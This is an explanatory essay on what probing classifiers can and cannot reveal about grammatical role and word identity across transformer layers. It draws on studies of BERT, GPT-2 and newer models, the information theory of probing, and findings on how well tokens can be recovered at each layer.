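# Word identity and sentence structure across the layers of language models: what probes can and cannot show

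## Layers, word vectors and probes

"The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" contain the same five words, but the two nouns swap roles, and only the word order shows who did the chopping. Given "onion", "chopped" and "chef" in random order, most readers would guess that the chef did it, which is right for the first sentence but wrong for the second.

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, turn every word they process into a long list of numbers. To find out what these numbers contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers for one word and predicts some property of it, such as whether it is the subject or the object. Probes are often very accurate, but they can correctly predict the role of a word such as "chef" from the word alone, without using the rest of the sentence.

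People can often guess who did what in a clause without word order or other grammatical cues. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took clauses with a subject and an object from ordinary text and kept only the verb and the two nouns. They removed any word endings that would give away the answer and showed people the words with the nouns in random order. English speakers picked the noun doing the action about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network given a similar task in 30 languages reached a median of 87%, though it had some extra help because its nouns kept their case endings. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that at most 10–15% of such clauses need word order or other grammatical cues to show who did what. People did best with a living subject and a lifeless object, as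 in "guys cooked food", and worst with the reverse, as in "shops have owners".

All of these clauses had two full nouns. Most English clauses with an object contain a pronoun, and forms such as "I" and "them" show whether the pronoun is the subject or the object. Including these clauses, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that English word order is redundant about 95% of the time. Testing a language model on ordinary sentences therefore mostly means testing it on sentences where the words alone are enough to identify the subject and object.

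### What a transformer does to a word

A language model learns by predicting words in a vast amount of text. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same context would produce a smaller error. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models.

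A transformer works on tokens. In linguistics, a token is one occurrence of a word in a text, while a type is the vocabulary item itself. "The chef thanked the other chef" has two tokens of the type "chef". In a transformer, a token can also be a piece of a word. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Anyone probing such a word has to decide which piece's numbers will represent the whole word.

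For each token the model holds a token vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. BERT, a Google model that researchers have probed more than almost any other, has a smaller version with 768 numbers per token and a larger one with 1,024. The first vector comes from a lookup table with one entry for each of about 30,000 tokens. The model adds a vector for the token's position and another for which of two text passages it belongs to, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*. The sum is the input embedding, or layer 0. In layer 0, the vector for "onion" contains no information about chopping, and it differs between "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" only because "onion" is the fifth word in one and the second in the other.

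Even so, layer 0 already contains some information about a noun's likely grammatical role, before the model has combined the noun with any other word. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Millière describes this in older word-embedding models, which gave each word type a single vector regardless of context, and it happens in a transformer's lookup table too. So "chef" probably ends up near other words for people, which are often the subjects of sentences.

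The layers do the combining. BERT's smaller version has 12 of them, the larger one 24. A layer takes in the vectors for all the tokens and updates each one in two steps, attention and then a small neural network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

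Attention brings in information from other tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to that token and adds a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, to the token's vector. The vector for "onion" can therefore pick up information from "chopped". The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Because only attention moves information between tokens, anything a vector contains about the rest of the sentence, beyond its own position, has come through attention.

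Models differ in which tokens attention can draw on. In BERT, each token's vector can draw on the whole text. Devlin and colleagues made this workable by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and training the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. GPT-2 and most current models learn to predict the next token, and each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it.

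This matters for grammatical roles. In "The onion the chef chopped; the carrots he left whole", "onion" is the object of "chopped", while in "The onion chopped the chef" it is the subject. A left-to-right model gives "onion" the same vector in both sentences at every layer, because the only text it has processed by then is "The onion". No probe could therefore label both vectors correctly. BERT's vectors for the two can differ from the first layer onwards. Reversing a sentence also tests GPT-2 unevenly, because only the second noun has the verb to its left.

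### A probing experiment from start to finish

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) probed BERT and GPT-2 for grammatical role (whether a noun is the subject or object of its clause). Their set-up is typical of probing.

They began with sentences that linguists had already annotated, taken from Universal Dependencies, an open project that labels grammar in the same way across languages. It now has 319 annotated collections in 179 languages, according to *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026). Each sentence comes with a dependency tree. One word is the root, normally the main verb, and every other word is attached to exactly one word by a labelled link. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) lists 37 kinds of link, including "nsubj" for a noun or pronoun as subject and "obj" for an object.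 In "The chef chopped the onion", the root is "chopped", "chef" is attached to it as nsubj, "onion" is attached to it as obj, and each "the" is attached to its noun. Swapping the nouns keeps the shape of the tree but makes "onion" the subject.

A role belongs to a clause, so a sentence can have several subjects. *Counting trees* (2025) works through "She stayed while I lit the fire", where "She" is the subject of "stayed", "I" is the subject of "lit" and "fire" is the object of "lit". The subject is also not always the doer, as in "The onion was chopped by the chef", where the subject is "onion". Papadimitriou and colleagues avoided that complication by using only subjects and objects of transitive verbs (verbs with an object).

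Next they ran the sentences through the model, which was frozen, meaning that its weights did not change. At every layer they saved the vector for each noun of interest, along with the noun's label from the tree. The training set had 864 subjects and 864 objects, so a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time.

Then they trained a separate probe for each layer. The probe for layer 5 receives only layer-5 vectors, not the sentence or the tree. They also trained a probe on the lookup-table entries, before the model adds position. This extra probe is useful because a layer-0 vector already includes the token's position, and English subjects tend to come early, so a layer-0 probe could use position to help identify subjects.

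The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of "subject" = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token vector, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, which together contain 769 numbers for a 768-number vector. An MLP probe puts a hidden layer between the vector and the answer, so it can detect combinations of entries that a weighted sum cannot. Papadimitriou and colleagues used an MLP probe with 64 hidden units. It has roughly 49,000 adjustable numbers for 1,728 training examples, so it is large enough to learn patterns itself from the training data.

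For this reason, probing studies measure accuracy on held-out text, sentences not used to train the probe. They usually plot accuracy against layer depth. The highest point on the curve shows where one kind of probe scored best on one dataset, which isn't necessarily where the model processes grammar. It doesn't show how far behind the other layers were or what information the probe relied on. Its position can also differ widely between models of similar size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports probes for semantic roles (who did something, to whom, when) at each layer of several frozen models. The best layer was 92% of the way up in GPT-2 Small but 33% of the way up in Pythia-160M, a left-to-right model of about the same size. In the smallest Pythia model, it was 17% of the way up.

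### Lexical and structural information

Held-out sentences contain many words that the probe saw in training. If "onion" was nearly always an object in the training sentences, the probe can learn to predict "object" from any vector for "onion", and it will usually be right in new sentences as long as "onion" is usually an object there too.

Lexical information can be inferred from the word type alone. For example, "chef" names a person, and "onion" is more often an object than a subject. Structural information can be inferred from how the words of a sentence are arranged and connected. Grammatical role is a structural property because, in English, the arrangement determines it whatever the words are. A probe takes a lexical shortcut when it gets the role right from lexical information.

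Suppose "onion" is the object in nine of every ten sentences where it is either the subject or the object. A probe that recognises only the word will score 90% by always labelling it an object, and will be wrong on sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The high average hides this shortcut, so experimenters have to examine the unusual sentences separately. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this by swapping subjects and objects, and found that BERT's early layers mostly reflected the word itself.

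Some cases fall between lexical and structural information. In the experiment by Mahowald and colleagues, people had the verb and the other noun as well as the word itself. Their paper gives the example of "baffled", "map" and "traveler". Travelers are often doers and maps rarely are, but the three words together suggest that the map baffled the traveler. A token vector from a middle layer could support the same inference if attention had mixed in information about the neighbouring words but not their order. So a probe that does better than the word alone would allow has used information from the context, but that information may not be structural.

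### Three claims a high accuracy might support

Suppose a probe at layer 8 distinguishes subjects from objects with 95% accuracy on held-out text. This might mean that the role can be read from the vector, that the model computed the role from the sentence, or that the model uses the role when it predicts words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, notes that studies have described successful probes as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a model's vectors, often without defining these terms precisely. Such loose terms make it easy to confuse the three claims.

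The experiment measures almost directly whether the role can be read from the vector. If the probe does far better than chance on new text, the vectors contain something that correlates with the role, at least for this kind of probe and text. A low score is weaker evidence that the role is missing. Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from a low score that a property is absent, because the probe may have been too simple to find it.

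A probe can use the lexical shortcut, predicting a word's role from its identity alone, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model computed the role from the sentence. At layer 0 the model can't have done so, because no token has yet received information from any other. At layer 8 it may have, but the same 95% accuracy could come from word identity preserved from the input. As Millière points out, a powerful probe trained on labelled examples may also recover the property by memorising the training set or using surface patterns, even if the model hasn't computed it. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word type a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels.

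Probe accuracy can't show whether the model uses the role. Belinkov objects that the model and the probe are trained in separate steps. The model is finished before the probe exists, and the probe's training doesn't involve the model's predictions. A vector may well carry what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. Choosing a linear probe doesn't solve this problem, because a simple probe only limits how much the probe can work out for itself. Some early researchers hoped it would, on the view that the network relies on any property simple enough for a weighted sum to find. Learning what the later layers do with the vector requires changing it and seeing whether the model's output changes.

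A model's heavy use of a signal does not prove the other two claims, because the signal may come from the word alone. After "The chef", a verb such as "chopped" is a good prediction partly because chefs chop things, and a left-to-right model can use that association without computing any sentence structure. Removing the signal would then make the model's predictions worse, even though the probe was reading little more than the word "chef".

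## Why depth should add context: architecture and information theory

Only attention moves information between tokens, so a probe at layer 0, before any attention, can detect only the word itself and, in some models, its position. From layer 1 onwards, the vector can also contain context. The word's original vector usually remains part of the sum, because each layer adds to the previous vector instead of replacing it.

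### The token vector as a running sum

With the rescaling included, a layer's update consists of two additions, one after the other:

x′ = x + attention(norm(x))

new x = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

Here x is the token's old vector, and "norm" is layer normalization, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard size. The attention step also uses the vectors of the other available tokens. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes this form of addition as widely adopted in large language models. BERT, an older model, normalizes after each addition, which rescales the old vector along with what was added to it.

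In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write the vector at any layer, apart from the rescaling, as the input embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far. They call this running sum the residual stream.

BERT and GPT-2 start the sum at layer 0 by adding a position vector to the word's vector. Many later models, including the Llama family, use position only inside attention, when they compute how much weight each token gets. In Llama, the layer-0 vector for "onion" is the same in every sentence, so a layer-0 probe can't use its position.

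The word's own vector stays in the sum by default. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and they found hints that some parts of the network do this. They also found that word embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, so later layers can add information without overwriting the word.

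Word identity also helps a left-to-right model predict the next token. A model with no layers could use only the current token, so it could at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues show that deeper transformers have the same direct path from embedding to output, and that it helps them predict word pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain.

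However, the embedding becomes a smaller part of the sum as the model adds more to it. Suppose a 12-layer model makes its 24 additions, each the same length as the embedding and pointing in an unrelated direction. The embedding would then make up 1/25 of the final vector's squared length, or 4%. Some model designers regard this dilution as a flaw. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 93 layers, replaces the fixed sum with learned weights over the outputs of earlier blocks of layers and the original embedding, so a late layer can draw on the embedding directly. In ordinary models, word identity may still be present in late layers but harder for a probe to find, and experiments are needed to measure how much harder.

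### What one attention layer can bring in

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each receiving token, a head multiplies every available token's vector by a learned matrix, averages the results, weighted by attention, and multiplies the average by another learned matrix.

At layer 1, attention can use only the input embeddings. In "The chef chopped the onion", BERT's first attention layer can add to the vector for "onion" the information that "chopped" is the third word. The vector for "onion" already contains its own position, fifth, so the MLP that follows could compute that the noun comes after the verb. In a simple active sentence, that is enough to identify "onion" as the object.

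BERT needs position vectors to represent word order. Without them, "onion" would get the same vector in both "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" at every layer, because attention would average over the same set of words.

The first attention layer works only with vectors that encode each word and its position. In "The onion that the chef chopped burned", "onion" is the subject of "burned", although "chopped" is closer to it. Information that "burned" is the verb of the main clause would help to link the two, but the vector for "burned" doesn't yet contain it at layer 1. Layer 2 can use vectors that layer 1 has updated with information from other words.

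Elhage and colleagues showed how limited a single step is by analysing left-to-right models with one attention layer and no MLP. Such a model combines simple word-pair statistics with patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier word A and the present word B make a next word C more or less likely. Other words in the text can weaken these patterns by reducing the attention weight that A receives, because the weights must add up to one.

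The architecture thus rules out context at layer 0, but it allows layers 1 to 4 to use it. BERT's first attention layer already has access to every word in the sentence, and simple clauses need only one step of attention. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that BERT's early layers mostly reflected the word itself, a pattern BERT learned in training. Another model could learn to combine words sooner, so the pattern has to be tested in each model.

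### The best score without the sentence

To tell whether a probe has used any context, researchers need to know the word-only baseline, which is the best accuracy attainable from the word type alone.

For each word type, the best rule always chooses the commonest role, and its accuracy is that role's share. Its overall accuracy is the average over all word types, weighted by how common each type is:

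word-only baseline = sum over word types of (the type's share of all examples × the share of its commonest role)

Here is a worked case with invented numbers, for a dataset of 1,000 examples and two nouns:

| Word type | Examples | As subject | As object | Share of commonest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chef | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% (subject) |
| onion | 400 | 20 | 380 | 95% (object) |

The word-only baseline scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86. The dataset has 500 subjects and 500 objects, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. A probe can therefore beat chance by 36 percentage points without any information about the sentence. The word-only rule's 140 mistakes are the cases where "chef" is an object or "onion" is a subject.

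Now suppose a layer-8 probe scores 95% on the same data. It gets 950 examples right, and at most 860 of those can be typical. So it must be right on at least 90 of the 140 unusual examples, which is impossible from the word alone. In BERT or GPT-2, the extra information might be only the noun's position. A layer-8 score of exactly 86% would be ambiguous, because the probe could be using context to get some unusual examples right while missing some typical ones.

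Real text has many rare nouns, and a noun that occurs only once has the same role in 100% of its occurrences, so applying the formula directly to the test sentences gives a baseline that is too high. Experimenters should instead take each word's most common role from the training sentences and score that rule on the test sentences. The rule still cannot predict the role of a word that is absent from the training sentences, but a probe on layer-0 vectors often can, because the vector for a new word such as "cook" is probably close to the vector for a familiar one such as "chef".

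### Information in a sentence and in one vector

We can make the same comparison in bits using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely roles, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. In the invented dataset, knowing the word type reduces this to 0.55 bits on average, so the type carries 0.45 bits of information about the role. If the full sentence always determines the role, it carries 1 bit.

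Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on some data can increase the information the data carry about something else:

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

By the data processing inequality, I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X), where I is mutual information, T is the property of interest, such as a noun's role, X is the data, and f is any computation on it. A frozen transformer computes each layer's vectors entirely from the previous layer's vectors. Taken together, the vectors for a sentence therefore can't gain information about a noun's role from one layer to the next, and no layer can hold more of it than the sentence itself.

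A token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next, because the model computes the new vector for "onion" from the old one and the vectors of other tokens. If the layer 0 vectors don't encode position, the noun's vector in the invented dataset could go from 0.45 bits of information about the noun's role at layer 0 to 1 bit at layer 1. In a left-to-right model, the vector can't contain more information about the role than the text up to and including the noun does.

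Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, draw a sceptical conclusion from the inequality. They treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a vector and a property. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a weaker one only gives a lower estimate.

Their main argument assumes that BERT never gives two tokens the same vector if they come from different sentences or different positions. This is plausible, since vectors can vary continuously and there are only countably many sentences. If so, a sentence could in principle be reconstructed from its vectors. Since each can then be computed from the other, the inequality applies in both directions, and neither can contain more information than the other. We therefore know before probing that BERT's vectors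 contain the same information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would only measure how much information English sentences contain about roles.

Pimentel and colleagues also ran probes in 11 languages, comparing a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word type a single fixed vector. In one task, the probe received the vectors for a word and for the word it depends on, and predicted the label of the link between them, such as nsubj or obj. For English, the uncertainty about the label was 4.48 bits before the probe received any vectors, 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. BERT therefore removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left. The paper presents this 0.55-bit difference as a gain of only 12% because it divides by the original 4.48 bits, most of which could be predicted from the two words alone.

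Some other results cannot be accurate estimates of mutual information. For parts of speech, BERT did slightly worse than fastText in six of the 11 languages. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they must carry at least as much information as the word does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. They also tried word vectors that started out random. These left 1.35 bits of uncertainty about English dependency labels, while fastText left 1.00, although both kinds of vector identify the word. The scores evidently depended on how easily a probe could extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

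### Usable information

In *Conditional probing*, a paper on measuring what a vector adds to a baseline such as the word alone, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text, because mutual information doesn't account for the work needed to decrypt it, but the plain text is far more useful to anyone who wants to know the topic. Similarly, a scheme that gave every sentence its own number would match BERT's vectors in mutual information, but a simple probe could do almost nothing with the numbers. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

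They use a different measure, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had introduced under the name V-information. It depends on a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct answer y after receiving the vector x. The penalty −log₂ f[x](y) is 0 bits if this probability is 1, and 1 bit if it is one half. H_V(Y) is the smallest average penalty that predictors in the family V can achieve without the vector. Usable information is how much the vector reduces this smallest average penalty. When V includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Most researchers train a probe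 to minimize this penalty, which amounts to searching for the best predictor in the probe's family, so the probe's result on new text estimates usable information.

A layer can increase usable information through computation, as decryption does. Suppose a noun's vector has one entry that is +1 if the noun comes before the verb and −1 if it comes after, and another that is +1 in active clauses and −1 in passive ones. The noun names the doer when the two entries have the same sign, as they do for "chef" in both "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion was chopped by the chef". If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe under this penalty gives every noun a probability of one half. The information usable by linear probes is then zero, even though the two entries together determine whether the noun names the doer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next MLP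 multiplies the two entries and stores the product in a third, a linear probe can extract the full bit, although the mutual information has not changed.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in real models in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They built a probe with the same form as an attention head and trained it to recover a sentence's dependency tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries on average 31.2 bits of information about its tree. By the 2020 argument, this figure is the same at every layer, but the amount their probe could use varied. It peaked at 28.0 bits at layer 7 of a multilingual BERT, and at 25.5 bits at layer 9 of RoBERTa, a model with a similar design.

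An untrained transformer with BERT's architecture did not make the trees available in this way, even though its attention also mixes information between words. Attention alone therefore doesn't make sentence structure easy to extract; the model also needs training. The experiment measured what an attention head could extract from the vectors, which may differ from what BERT's own heads extract. None of BERT's heads had attention weights that closely resembled dependency trees, and it remains open whether BERT uses the available information when computing those weights.

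### Different texts almost always get different vectors

The 2020 argument relied on the assumption that different sentences never share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for left-to-right transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They considered all texts up to some maximum length and the final-layer vector of each text's last token. If the model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one no two different texts share that vector, which means the mapping from texts to vectors is injective.

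The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights fall in with probability zero. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the texts rules out the first case. If the texts differ before the last token, an attention head that concentrates on the first difference can separate them. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent has probability zero of moving the weights to a point where the distance is zero.

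They also searched for collisions, meaning pairs of texts with the same vector. They compared about five billion pairs from 100,000 texts and found no collisions at any layer they checked. For GPT-2 Small, they also exactly reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each. Their algorithm used the vectors for all the tokens at one layer and tried candidate tokens one position at a time.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the proof to each layer separately and tested Llama and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the vectors to 8 bits per entry. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers.

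In a left-to-right model, every token is the last token of the text up to that point. Its vector therefore almost always identifies all of that text, and the tests suggest this is already true at layer 1. The mutual information between a noun's vector and its role can then reach its limit after one layer. If a probe's accuracy keeps rising until layer 8, the later layers have probably made existing information easier to extract.

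In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the vectors of any two texts grew from 0.001 at the first layer to 0.620 at the last. But vectors also get longer with depth, and when von Strauss corrected for length, the separation stayed roughly stable across layers. Larger distances alone therefore don't explain why a property becomes easier to extract.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why probes fail. A failed probe shows that that kind of probe, given its training data, could not extract the information. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

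The theorem doesn't cover BERT, though uniqueness remains a plausible assumption for it. A left-to-right model's vector lacks any information that depends on later words, so a better probe couldn't recover it.

Injectivity also limits what a successful probe can show. If the text up to a noun determines its role, the noun's vector almost certainly contains the role in some form, whether or not the model has computed it. It is more useful to find the simplest probe that can extract the role, and the layer from which it can do so.

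## Word identity read from each layer

Each layer adds to a token's vector, so the input embedding remains part of the sum, but the architecture doesn't determine how easily a probe can still identify the word after 12 or 32 layers. This affects every probe for grammatical role, because a probe that can identify the word can predict its role from the word alone, without using the sentence's structure.

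### How much a word's vectors vary

One early approach was to compare a word's vectors across sentences, as Ethayarajh (2019) did in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* He studied BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. ELMo is an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention and processes a sentence one word at a time. For each word and layer, he calculated self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the word's vectors in different sentences. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

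Raw similarities can mislead because even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions in these models. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity between random words at the same layer. After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was near 0, so a word's vectors in two sentences were hardly more alike than those of two random words. "The", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they are not especially ambiguous. Ethayarajh concludes that a word's vectors vary mainly because its contexts vary, not because it has several meanings.

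Low self-similarity doesn't show that a probe would fail to identify the word. The vectors for "onion" could differ in most of their entries while a few entries always marked the word, and a linear probe could rely on those few. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a map from the vectors at each layer of BERT back to the input embeddings. They then checked whether, among the embeddings of the tokens in the same text, the map's output was closest to the right one. Most tokens remained identifiable, though less reliably in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since each text had only 58 tokens on average and BERT's input embeddings include position, which helps to tell tokens apart. Brunner and colleagues criticised studies that probed for properties of a word without checking how much of the word the vector still represented.

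### Why the training task matters

A model's training task affects how much information about the current word remains in late layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on the same text from the same starting weights. One learned to predict the next word, one to recover masked words as BERT does, and one to translate. To estimate how much information each layer's vectors held about the input token, the researchers sorted vectors for the 1,000 most common words and word pieces into 10,000 clusters and measured how much a vector's cluster revealed about its token.

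Information about word identity fell with depth in the next-word model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

The difference makes sense given what each model uses its final vectors to predict. In "The chef chopped the onion", a next-word model uses its final vector for "chopped" to predict "the", and "chopped" is only a clue to that. A masked-word model uses its final vector at the same position to predict "chopped" itself. During training, the input at that position may be a mask or a random word, so the model has to gather context before it can predict the original word.

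A second test gave very similar results. Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 vectors for a word such as "is" with 9,000 for similar words such as "are" and "was", and checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

Both tests measure how clearly the vectors separate by word. Given the uniqueness result of Nikolaou and colleagues, the decline in the next-word model probably means that the word became harder to extract, not that it disappeared.

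### Base forms and inflections in 25 models

Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025; published at ACL 2026) extended this work to six languages and 25 models, from BERT to models with 8 billion weights. At each layer, one probe predicted a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and another its inflection ("past" for "walked"). The English data had 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 7,848 base forms and eight kinds of inflection.

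The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on English. The last column shows the range for inflection over the same five depths.

| Model | Base form, layer 0 | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 86 | 77 | 67 | 56 | 51 | 93–98 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 91 | 81 | 67 | 48 | 31 | 94–98 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84 | 74 | 67 | 62 | 53 | 91–97 |
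| Pythia-6.9B | 98 | 93 | 87 | 83 | 77 | 94–98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94 | 82 | 69 | 79 | 73 | 94–97 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83 | 88 | 76 | 81 | 76 | 90–97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 95 | 77 | 81 | 78 | 92–98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 75 | 91–98 |

In the English models, base-form accuracy starts between about 80% and 100% and ends lower. In BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia it falls steadily. In Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 it dips at mid-depth, partly recovers, then falls again. Li and Subramani mostly discuss averages over groups of models, which hide this dip. Even in the last layer, a linear probe finds the right base form about three-quarters of the time in the models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

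BERT doesn't show the late recovery that Voita and colleagues found in their masked-word model. The results may not conflict, because Voita and colleagues tested only very common tokens, whereas most errors in the newer study involve rare base forms.

Probe accuracy for inflection stays near 90% or above at every layer. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep such grammatical features while their representations move away from the word's identity. They also give a simpler possible explanation, that choosing among thousands of base forms is much harder than choosing among eight inflections. A vector with too little detail to distinguish "onion" from "carrot" could still show that the noun is singular.

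Inflection also depends mostly on the word itself ("walked" is a past form in any sentence), so probes already score 90% or more at layer 0. The small rise by the middle layers, from 93% to 98% in BERT, may come from context, which can show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb.

Some of the low scores reflect the probe more than the model. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, the linear probe identified 53% of base forms and the MLP probe only 7.5%. The MLP probe compressed each vector into 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of answers, and it evidently failed to learn the task in that layer. Even the successful base-form probes scored only slightly higher than probes trained on random labels.

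Li and Subramani report that base-form accuracy fell furthest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, but no single kind of probe fell that far in their detailed figures. Linear probes ended at 61–80%, while MLP probes fell from 46–60% to 23–44%. For linear probes, the decline in Turkish wasn't clearly steeper than in French or German. The Turkish dataset was also the smallest, with 20,881 words, which is another reason for caution.

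Li and Subramani also probed the attention outputs separately from the running sum. In middle layers, base-form accuracy was roughly 20–40% for attention outputs and 60–90% for the running sum. This fits the architecture, since only the sum directly includes the token's own embedding. Probes recovered inflection from both with 70–100% accuracy.

To find out when these patterns arise, Li and Subramani probed versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. Inflection accuracy was high from the earliest versions. Base-form accuracy was highest early in training and then declined, especially in deeper layers. Voita and colleagues cite a similar result for recurrent networks, in which untrained networks preserved word identity better than trained ones. Training adjusts a network's weights to turn the input into predictions, which can discard information about the input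 that random weights preserve.

### Words that arrive in pieces

Base-form accuracy sometimes rises after layer 0. The clearest cases are the Qwen2.5 models in French, German, Russian and Turkish, where linear probe accuracy rises from 32–54% at layer 0 to roughly 85–98% a quarter of the way through the layers.

This is probably because these models split many words into pieces, and Li and Subramani used the vector for the last piece. At layer 0, the vector for "istics", the last piece of "linguistics", could equally belong to "statistics". A probe can identify the whole word only after attention has added information from the earlier pieces to that vector.

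Individual tokens may become harder to identify as a model combines them into words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that information about the current and previous tokens faded rapidly in early layers at the last tokens of names and of words with several tokens. They treat this as a sign that the model has combined the tokens into a single vocabulary item, and they use it to find such items in two Llama models.

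*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes a related effect in models given a word one character at a time. Researchers compared the resulting vectors with the model's input embeddings and could recover the word's usual token, although that token was never in the input.

### Recovering the exact token

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, asked how well a probe can recover the exact input token at each layer. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, along with two embedding models, which developers train to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Their probe works in two steps:

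z = W h + b

score of token v = cosine similarity between z and e_v

Here h is the token vector at one layer, W a learned matrix, b a learned list of constants, and e_v the input embedding of token v. The probe converts the scores for the whole vocabulary into probabilities, and its top choice counts as correct if it matches the input token. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and training slightly penalizes moving W far from the identity. In effect, the probe tests whether one linear map can turn a layer's vectors back into their input embeddings.

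The probe did very well in the earliest layers, then declined to its worst performance around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. This last decline fits the pattern that Voita and colleagues found in their model trained to predict the next word.

The two recent studies give their probes different tasks. Li and Subramani's probe should give the same answer for "walk" and "walked", while Rizwan and colleagues' probe has to distinguish them. When a word is split into several pieces, Li and Subramani's probe has to identify the whole word, but Rizwan and colleagues' probe only has to identify the piece. Combining the pieces into a word can therefore help the first probe and hurt the second.

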